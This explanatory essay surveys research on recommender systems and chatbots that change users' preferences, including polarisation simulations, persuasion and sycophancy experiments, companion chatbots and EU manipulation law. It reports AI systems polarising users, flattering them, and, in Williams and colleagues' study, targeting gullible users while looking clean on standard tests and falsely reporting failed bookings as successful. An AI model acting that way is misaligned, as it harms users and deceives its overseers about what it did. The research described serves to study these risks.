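*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a system whose makers score it on how well it predicts what people will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. For example, a news site that fills its pages with inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers, leaving a more uniform audience, and may change what the remaining readers are interested in. Both changes can raise the score, but the makers wanted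 better predictions about the readers they already had.

The incentive is stronger for systems that plan ahead. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and comes to favour those that bring the most reward over time. If the reward is future viewing, training will favour any sequence of recommendations that raises it, whether it suits users' tastes or changes them. This can happen even if the program has no concept of a taste.

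Kasirzadeh and Evans demonstrated the problem in a simulation. Their program made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and earned a reward when the user clicked. Based on some studies of social media, they assumed that people who see articles from the other side grow more attached to their own side.

With left-wing users, the program used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. Those recommendations made them more partisan, so they clicked more often on the left-wing articles it recommended afterwards. The program also learned to polarise right-wing users, but not centrist users.

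A system that only gave people what they liked would have had no reason to give up clicks in the second quarter. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that a system exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect tastes. This is easy to check in a simulation but hard on a real platform, where nobody can switch off the effect. They built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so their results show that an ordinary learning method can find such a strategy if one exists, but not that one exists on Facebook.

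### Systems that look only at the next click

One apparent solution is to reward a system only for the next click, so that it gains nothing from a change of taste that leads to more clicks next month. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" here, because changing users would still improve the system's results over time, but the learning process does not take this into account.

They found that a routine engineering decision can bring the incentive back. In population-based training, engineers train many copies of a program and periodically replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy learns only from immediate results, but the replacement happens later, after any change in the copy's users has affected its score. Copies that happen to make their users more predictable therefore tend to survive. In a simulated news service, this method changed users' interests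 earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did. A company could produce the same effect by hand if it tried several versions of a next-click system and kept whichever had the most viewing after three months.

Krueger and colleagues also tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the copies among separate groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from changes it caused. This worked in very simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

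A next-click system can also change tastes, even though it has no incentive to. It shows people whatever they are most likely to click on now, and seeing a lot of something may change how much they like it. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns in its abstract that such shifts can be systematic and unwanted.

Short-sightedness causes another problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less. A system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid such headlines, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon lets a system discover slower kinds of influence and benefit from them, but it also helps the system detect harms that eventually reduce viewing, though not harms that leave people watching happily.

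### A model in which preferences change

The usual mathematical model for such systems, a Markov decision process, contains a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward function that scores every step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score. Because the reward function never changes, the model assumes the user's preferences are fixed too.

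Carroll and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption. They add a variable, θ, for the user's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how the user rates an outcome. The reward for a step becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), the score a user in state of mind θ would give action *a* when it leads from situation *s* to situation *s′*. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation. A user in one state of mind can also score what happens to her in another, as when someone sober judges what she would do drunk. The same sequence of events can therefore have several total scores, and the designer has to decide which one the system should maximise.

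An invented example shows how much depends on this decision. A system makes three recommendations to a user, who reads or watches whatever it shows her. She starts in state A, in which an article is worth 6 to her and a short video clip is worth 4. Watching a clip moves her permanently to state B, in which an article is worth 2 and a clip is worth 10.

If the system shows her three articles, she stays in A and enjoys each one at 6, for a total of 18. If it shows her three clips, she enjoys the first at 4 and the other two at 10, for a total of 24. A system that maximizes the enjoyment she feels at the time will therefore choose the clips. By her initial preferences, however, the clips are worth only 4 each, or 12 in total, which is less than the 18 for the articles. By the preferences she ends up with, the clips are worth 30, while the articles are still worth 18 because she would have stayed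 in A.

The system's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. A system that considers only the next click would show her an article every time, because 6 is more than 4. Planning two steps ahead is enough to make clips the better choice, by 14 to 12. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for users who can change once and cannot change back. If the change can raise such a user's long-run average enjoyment above the best she could have had without it, a system that maximises felt enjoyment and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

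They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table applies each one to the example, assuming that without the system the user would have kept reading articles.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Enjoyment as the user feels it at each step | Clips, 24 to 18 | Rewards changing people if their new tastes are easier to satisfy |
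| Final reward | The whole sequence, judged by her preferences at the end | Clips, 30 to 18 | Ignores any objection she had beforehand |
| Initial reward | The whole sequence, judged by her preferences at the start | Articles, 18 to 12 | Can lock in her starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The sequence, judged by the preferences she would have had without the system | Articles, 18 to 12 | Gives no credit for improving on how she would have developed anyway |
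| Constrained real-time reward | Felt enjoyment, but only if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Articles; three clips are ruled out | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Enjoyment of the next item only | Articles, 6 to 4 each time | Can still change tastes, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | The sequence, judged by one set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Articles if that set is A; clips if it is B | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
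| ParetoUD | Outcomes at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could have | Articles, because A rates the clips below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the first objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues note that, to maximise its reward, such a system has to model, at least implicitly, how users' tastes change.

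The alternative of judging everything by a person's initial preferences does not always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. This objective can also entrench a bad starting point. If the user in the earlier example had started in B, the objective would have favoured clips, even if some later experience had returned her to A.

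ParetoUD (short for "unambiguous desirability"), one of Carroll and colleagues' proposals, is meant to avoid siding with any one self. It considers only policies that every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction, and picks one that cannot be improved for one self without making things worse for another. This protects the user in state A from the clips. But it gives every self a veto, so a person's wish to remain ignorant or addicted could block a change that most people would welcome.

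### When the clips are music lessons

Suppose the three clips are music lessons. At first the user would rather read an article, but after one lesson she enjoys music far more and finds articles dull. Every number in the example stays the same, so the lessons score 24 by the preferences she has at the time of each lesson, 12 by her initial preferences and 30 by her final ones. Many people who would object to a system that hooked her on clips would be glad of one that introduced her to music.

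The same holds for Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. The mathematics of that example also describes Diana's case. She is too tired to want an AI trainer's nudges but is glad of them after exercising. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, no formula based only on the rewards and how they change can give the right answer in both cases.

The model arguably leaves out relevant facts, and a better one would record whether the lessons taught her something true, whether she had asked for them, and whether she could stop. Carroll and colleagues accept that part of their argument depends on the model being incomplete, though they doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. They also suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences, which would give higher-order preferences a place in the model. But a designer who adds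 these facts has already decided that they matter, and the sums cannot justify that decision. The new label doesn't make the lessons legitimate either, since a music school could deceive its pupils or trap them in a contract.

### Limits on how far a system may push

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to limit influence without first defining which influence is good. They propose that designers list some "safe shifts", meaning preference changes they have no particular reason to worry about, and penalise a system for moving users far from these shifts. Their two candidates are no change from the user's initial preferences and the way her preferences would develop if she saw a random selection of items, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender.

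They tested this on simulated users whose choices became less random if their tastes moved in certain directions, so the system could gain by moving them. A long-horizon system scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for a next-click system. But its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by the users' initial preferences, against 1.99 for the next-click system. Both systems pushed users towards the same tastes, but the long-horizon one pushed much harder.

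When the researchers added the penalties, the long-horizon system's score by initial preferences rose to 6.21, while its engagement score fell to 5.28. They call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which would probably matter to a company that earns money from viewing. It also left the system with lower engagement than the unpenalised next-click system.

The 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues also showed that a designer might estimate such shifts before releasing a system. A model trained only on what simulated users had seen and chosen often gave inaccurate estimates of the size of the shifts, but still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But to infer tastes from choices, the researchers had to assume a rule linking the two. They warn that real people may not follow such a rule, and that real tastes also depend on beliefs about the world.

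*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a budget for influence. At each step, the designer measures the distance between the preferences a user is expected to have under the system and those expected under some baseline policy. These distances must not add up to more than a fixed total, *B*, and none may exceed a cap, *δ*max. The total limits how much the system changes the user, and the cap is meant to prevent sudden changes.

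In the example, suppose the distance between A and B is 1 and the baseline is that she keeps reading articles. Three clips put her in B for the second and third steps, so they use 2 units of the budget. A budget of 1 would rule out three clips but allow an article followed by two clips, which puts her in B only for the third step. Her enjoyment of that sequence would be 20, compared with 18 for articles alone. A budget below 1 would rule out that sequence too.

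An advantage of the budget is that a designer can set it without deciding whether clips are good for people, but this also means it restricts music lessons just as tightly. The budget can also miss influence because it compares expected preferences. A system equally likely to push a user to either of two opposite extremes could leave the average unchanged and appear to have had no influence.

### The choice of baseline

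Both proposals measure influence against what would have happened otherwise, so someone has to specify that baseline. Changing it can reverse the system's choice. Carroll and colleagues' penalised system in 2022 gave equal weight to felt enjoyment, initial preferences and "natural" preferences. If the user in the example would naturally have stayed in A, three articles score 18 on each measure, or 54 in total. Three clips score 24 for felt enjoyment and 12 on each of the other two measures, or 48 in total. The penalties therefore work, and the system chooses articles.

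Now suppose the baseline is a random feed that shows articles and clips equally often. This feed would probably show the user a clip early on, so she would have a one-in-two chance of being in B by the second step and a three-in-four chance by the third. Judged by these "natural" preferences, three articles are worth 13 and three clips are worth 19.5. The totals become 49 for articles and 55.5 for clips, so the penalised system chooses clips, even though the user and the recommendations are the same as before.

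A random feed isn't neutral, because its contents depend on what people have uploaded. If half of all new videos are gambling advertisements, about half of a random selection will be too. An absence of intervention isn't neutral either. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that this baseline fails if someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and suggests that a human tutor might be a better comparison for education. It concedes that the choice of baseline is a normative commitment.

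Lobotomy's defenders also used a baseline when they compared their patients with people left for years on a back ward. The Bureau of Prisons compared START with segregation units that it ran itself. A platform that measured its new system against its old one would have a similar problem, since the old system may already have shaped what its users want. Limits on how far preferences may move from a baseline are still useful as a warning, because a large departure from several baselines is a good reason to investigate. But staying within the limits doesn't show that a change is legitimate.

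### What experiments on real feeds have found

Simulations show what a system could gain by changing people, but not how easily people change. Field experiments observe real users, though *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that they tend to be short and that platforms restrict what researchers can do. A feed might alter a person's attitudes (such as how warmly she feels towards a political party), habits (such as how long she spends on a site) or desires (such as what she would like to see or do). Most of the best evidence concerns attitudes.

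Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users by putting posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removing political advertisements. The changes greatly affected which political content people saw and engaged with, according to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), but had no detectable effect on polarisation. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports this null result for the changes to like-minded sources and reshared posts.

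These results count against the idea that a few months of a different feed will easily change someone's politics, but they don't show that feeds have no influence. Someone who has followed politics for 20 years may not change her mind just because her feed is reordered, and the participants' friends were still using the old feed. The experiments also removed features of the feed, whereas the simulated systems searched for whatever would change people.

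Later researchers used browser extensions to reorder posts without a platform's co-operation. Piccardi and colleagues changed how many hostile partisan posts people saw on X, formerly Twitter. Seeing more of them made people feel colder towards the other party, and seeing fewer made them feel warmer. After ten days the difference was about 2 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a 100-degree scale for rating warmth. Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between the platform's algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They found mixed effects on political opinions and engagement, but none on hostility between the parties.

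The largest of these experiments ran for six months around the 2024 election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some alternatives moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion. Others added reliable news, or posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. A university review board approved the study, and the participants gave informed consent but did not know which feed they had.

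Across the five alternatives combined, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth. On their full index, which also included questions about social distance, the effect was very small, at 0.027 standard deviations. It was statistically significant, but the index was one of ten main outcomes, so the result needs repeating.

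The alternative feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The sample may not represent users in general, since 17,095 people installed the extension but only 3,739 answered the last survey, and 62 per cent of the sample leaned Democratic. The researchers found no sign that dropping out had biased the comparison. They expect a platform could achieve more by changing everyone's feed, because the extension did not work on phones and people who write posts had no reason to adapt.

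Habits also changed slightly. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, while time on X rose by 19 seconds. A platform might therefore reduce hostility without losing viewers, at least on X. But these figures are little evidence of what users desire. A user may spend longer on X because the feed now suits the tastes she already had, just as the patients at Anna State Hospital worked for tokens without coming to like the work.

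A better test of desire would be to give people back their old feed, or let them choose freely what to watch, and see whether they still looked for the new kind of post. Deci did something similar when he stopped paying students and timed how long they kept working on the puzzle. None of these feed experiments tested whether a platform's system had learned to change people for its own gain. Testing that would require comparing a system trained on long-term viewing with one trained to ignore its effects on taste.

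## Chatbots that persuade, flatter and befriend

A recommender system influences people through the items it selects, while a chatbot can also answer their objections, take their side in a quarrel and ask how their day went. Researchers have run large randomised experiments on chatbot persuasion, flattery and companionship. Most measured what people believed or did afterwards, and only a few came close to measuring what they wanted.

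### Persuasion by argument

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each person rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with a statement about British policy, before and after a conversation in which the model tried to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants' agreement moved about 9 points further than that of a control group who had no such conversation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

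Giving the models personal information about users added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. The number of facts mattered more. Of the eight sets of instructions the researchers tried, the most effective told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Asking the model to appeal to people's moral values worked worse than this basic instruction.

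Some of the models' factual claims were wrong, which makes their influence look less like rational persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the claims, mostly with another AI model, and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

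People can use facts too, but not as fast. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. The researchers then slowed a model to a human writing pace of about 55 words every minute and a half. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

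Nobody can check 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes. The participants' sense that the other side had lied was also almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

The experiments could not show why making more claims persuades more people. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a long list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Under the first two explanations, the chatbot would be engaging people's judgement, at least if its claims were true, but under the third it would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is much closer to manipulation.

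Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The participants had also been paid, and few people would otherwise sit through a long political argument with a chatbot. But the experiments were brief, and someone who consults a chatbot every day may hear the same case many times.

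Opinions about policy are partly preferences, but when they change, it may be only because the beliefs behind them have changed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation, since the conversations that changed opinions most were also the ones people felt they had learned the most from.

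In the same study's second experiment, people whom a chatbot had urged to sign a real petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had chatted about something neutral. Arguing from facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand. The extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, so the chatbot was largely getting people to act on preferences they already had.

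Charitable giving shows a similar gap between acts and lasting preferences. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. Neither conversation had a detectable effect when the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, so there is no sign that the AI had made people more generous.

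### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many people would welcome an AI that could talk someone out of a false and harmful belief. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this with people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Some of them discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds, and it offered evidence that addressed their own reasons for believing it. Others talked to it about something unrelated. The discussions reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. They also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that the AI had not mentioned.

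The published data contained errors. The journal Science warned readers about them because of inconsistent rules for excluding participants and stray rows in the dataset, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data for 2,044 believers, and the main results were the same. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that the method also works on antisemitic theories.

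These are changes of belief, though they can alter what people want to do, and Costello and colleagues found some changes in believers' intentions. The influence was arguably legitimate because it worked through evidence. A believer could dispute each point, look it up afterwards, and later explain what had changed his mind.

The same models can argue just as well for a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People who heard the theory promoted rated the model as more informative, and afterwards trusted AI more, than people who heard it debunked. Their approval was therefore not evidence that the AI had informed them.

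Some results were more encouraging. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and one newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A later correction could also undo the damage. Debunking greatly improved the mock social media posts that people wrote, while promotion had little effect on them.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that an accurate AI persuader could also help small charities compete with richer rivals, and that voters might be better informed if it replaced misleading campaigns. They also warn that it could strengthen whoever controls the best models. Since listeners cannot reliably pick out false claims, the benefits depend heavily on the companies that build and deploy these systems.

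### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

A company can unintentionally teach a chatbot to flatter people. Developers use reinforcement learning to make a model favour the kinds of answers that score well, and the scores can come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people press thumbs-up more often when a chatbot agrees with them, training on those ratings will make it agree more often, even with users who would rather hear the truth. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

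On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In another statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

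OpenAI's tests of the update before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It is unclear from OpenAI's account how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed, because several things changed at once. But the account shows why asking users whether they like a chatbot is a poor way to find out whether it flatters them.

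In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of such ratings in isolation. They took a small model that already had safety training and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users asked a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings when it encouraged them. The model soon learned to encourage these users.

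The researchers then changed the simulation so that only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2 per cent from clues in their background, such as signs that they were gullible, and encouraged only them. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before the training. Anyone checking a random sample of its conversations would probably have seen good advice.

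In another task, the chatbot tried to book tickets for users, but the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see what had happened, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second AI model to filter such lies out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the booking instead, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to make the trip. It tried to weaken a wish that it could not satisfy, instead of admitting the failure. The simulated recommender systems in the previous section could gain in a similar way, by making users easier to please.

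Williams and colleagues chose tasks in which they expected trouble and designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Their experiments therefore show that training on approval can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does so with real people.

Experiments with real people suggest that flattery can affect their judgement. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or did not. According to the summary of findings on such conflicts in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), flattered users became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, and they trusted the flattering AI more. Their greater certainty is a change of belief, while their reduced willingness to make peace is closer to a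 change of preference, although a wish reported just after a conversation may not last.

One suggested remedy for flattery is to warn people about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about real conflicts. Some saw a label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but the label did not reliably stop it from making them feel more in the right or less willing to repair the relationship. Flattery can therefore work on people who know about it, so a company cannot make it acceptable just by disclosing it.

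Flattery may also change how people feel about each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over several weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time, but did not make them humbler about their opinions or closer to the people in their lives. If talking to friends starts to seem like hard work compared with talking to an AI, people may want to do less of it.

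### Companions that people want more and like less

People usually want what they enjoy, but a gambler may keep going back to a slot machine that has stopped being fun. Psychologists call the pleasure "liking" and the urge to continue "wanting". In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a friendly chatbot could make wanting and liking diverge.

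A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern in these numbers that made a model warmer and more personal, and created five versions of the model by adding or subtracting different amounts of that pattern. The warmest versions joked, expressed feelings and talked about experiences they could not have had, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

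At first, people found the warm versions much more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones better. Signs of wanting moved the other way:

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the AI | 11 points higher at first | Gap fell to 4 points |
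| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher on average | Rose for both, but faster with warm versions |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | 10 points higher on average | Fell for both, but faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher at the end | Measured only before and after |

About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the estimate was one in 11. But a single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later.

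This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot can change a desire, because people who happened to get a warm version ended up wanting more AI company. The change was modest, though, and was measured by what people reported. Sadness rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, and people who intend to seek out a companion may not do so. Participants could also spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44 per cent did, but people with warm versions were no more likely to do so, on average, than people with cold ones.

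Wanting something more while enjoying it less is not always a bad sign. People find old friends less exciting than new ones but miss them more. But friendships usually bring other benefits as the novelty wears off, and Kirk and colleagues found no sign of these in a four-week trial of AI chatbots. Participants felt less understood as the trial went on, and those given a warm version of the AI ended up no happier or less lonely than those given a cold one. Participants who discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so this does not show that they would have been better off without one. Averages in a general population can also hide serious harm to a few people, such as the harm alleged in lawsuits over the deaths of young users.

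The warm versions also made people more inclined to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, and somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious. These beliefs could affect what people want, because someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings has more reason to keep it company.

The version that people found most engaging and grew most attached to was only moderately warm, and Kirk and colleagues judged that typical commercial models of 2025 were already fairly close to it. Companies often train models on ratings of single conversations, which would favour warmth because it appeals most at first. Ratings gathered over a month would favour it less. A company could therefore use ratings from longer periods to build a chatbot that people enjoyed using but were less sad to give up.

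### Handing over judgement

Experiments can show how a chatbot can affect people, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that might distort a user's grasp of reality or lead the user to rely on the model's judgement instead of their own.

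Such conversations were rare, but at the rates Anthropic found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 (roughly one in 1,300) with a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. About 300,000 (one in 330) would involve a severely vulnerable user. Software development and similar technical work made up about 40 per cent of use and carried very little risk, so the problem was concentrated in conversations on other subjects.

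These figures mostly describe the potential for disempowerment, Anthropic's term for users losing their own judgement. Anthropic found lower rates of actual disempowerment. It was also studying its own product, without a comparison group. When someone lets Claude decide whether she should leave her husband, the record of the conversation cannot show what she would have wanted if she had talked to a friend, or to nobody. A user who later realises that she acted against her own values may never tell the chatbot, so the company would not learn of it from her ratings.

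## Laws and company rules on manipulation by AI

If a chatbot leads someone to act against her own values and neither she nor the company notices, only an outsider can correct the problem. The European Union gives outsiders the most explicit power to do so. Its 2024 AI Act bans some manipulative AI, while American officials rely mostly on consumer law and new state chatbot rules.

### The European ban

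Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, both to companies that supply AI systems and to organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from the same month, explain its conditions. The guidelines do not bind the courts. A system breaks the ban only if it meets every condition:

- It uses a subliminal technique, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
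- The technique substantially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to.
- It does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they score well in training, as Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist did. But a company can fall outside the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

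Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require an impaired decision, because these people may already find it harder to protect themselves. Loneliness does not count as such a situation, since anyone can be lonely, so an app that exploited lonely adults would usually be banned only if it met the conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

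In one of the guidelines' examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission says the ban does not cover it because the health benefit outweighs some temporary discomfort. The example does not specify whether the smokers know about the technique. If they don't, they are in much the same position as the uninformed emetine patients in Seattle, and the ban would allow the chatbot to wrong them as long as it benefited them.

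One reason to require harm is that a ban without this condition might cover a good deal of ordinary advertising, and the maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has shown that it can base a ban on consent instead. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). But consent is easier to check for a single image than for months of conversation.

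### Would a slow change of desire count?

Suppose a companion app makes a man a little fonder of its company each week, until he would rather talk to it than see his friends. Such a gradual change could still fall under the ban, because under the guidelines psychological harm can build up over time. They describe a companion app that uses emotional cues to make its users dependent, leading to addiction-like behaviour and possibly suicide. An app that makes itself more appealing without creating unhealthy dependency is outside the ban. If the man is content and only less sociable than before, a regulator would struggle to prove significant harm.

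The conditions about decisions are also difficult to apply. By the end of the year the man spends each evening as he wants to, so it is hard to identify a decision that the app distorted. A regulator could reply that he was never properly informed. The European Commission defines an informed decision as one that takes account of the system's possible effects on the person's behaviour, and nobody had warned him that the app might change what he wanted. This is a good argument, but the regulator would still have to establish what he would have done without the app, which raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

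A company that slowly changed what someone wanted could therefore break the ban if the person ended up seriously dependent. Changing a person's tastes almost certainly would not break it if they stayed healthy and solvent, even if the company did it secretly.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, comes closer to regulating desire. It would require chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that each message from a companion may be harmless while the pattern over months is not. He also thinks companies will find it hard to tell where attachment becomes dependency. Tracking wanting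 and liking separately, as Kirk and colleagues did in a month-long trial, may be one way to look for the difference, though they tested only adults.

### Enforcement by December 2026

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty under either manipulation ban. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the bans, explains part of the delay. The enforcement rules did not apply until 2 August 2026, and in May member states were still choosing their national authorities and had no practical experience to report.

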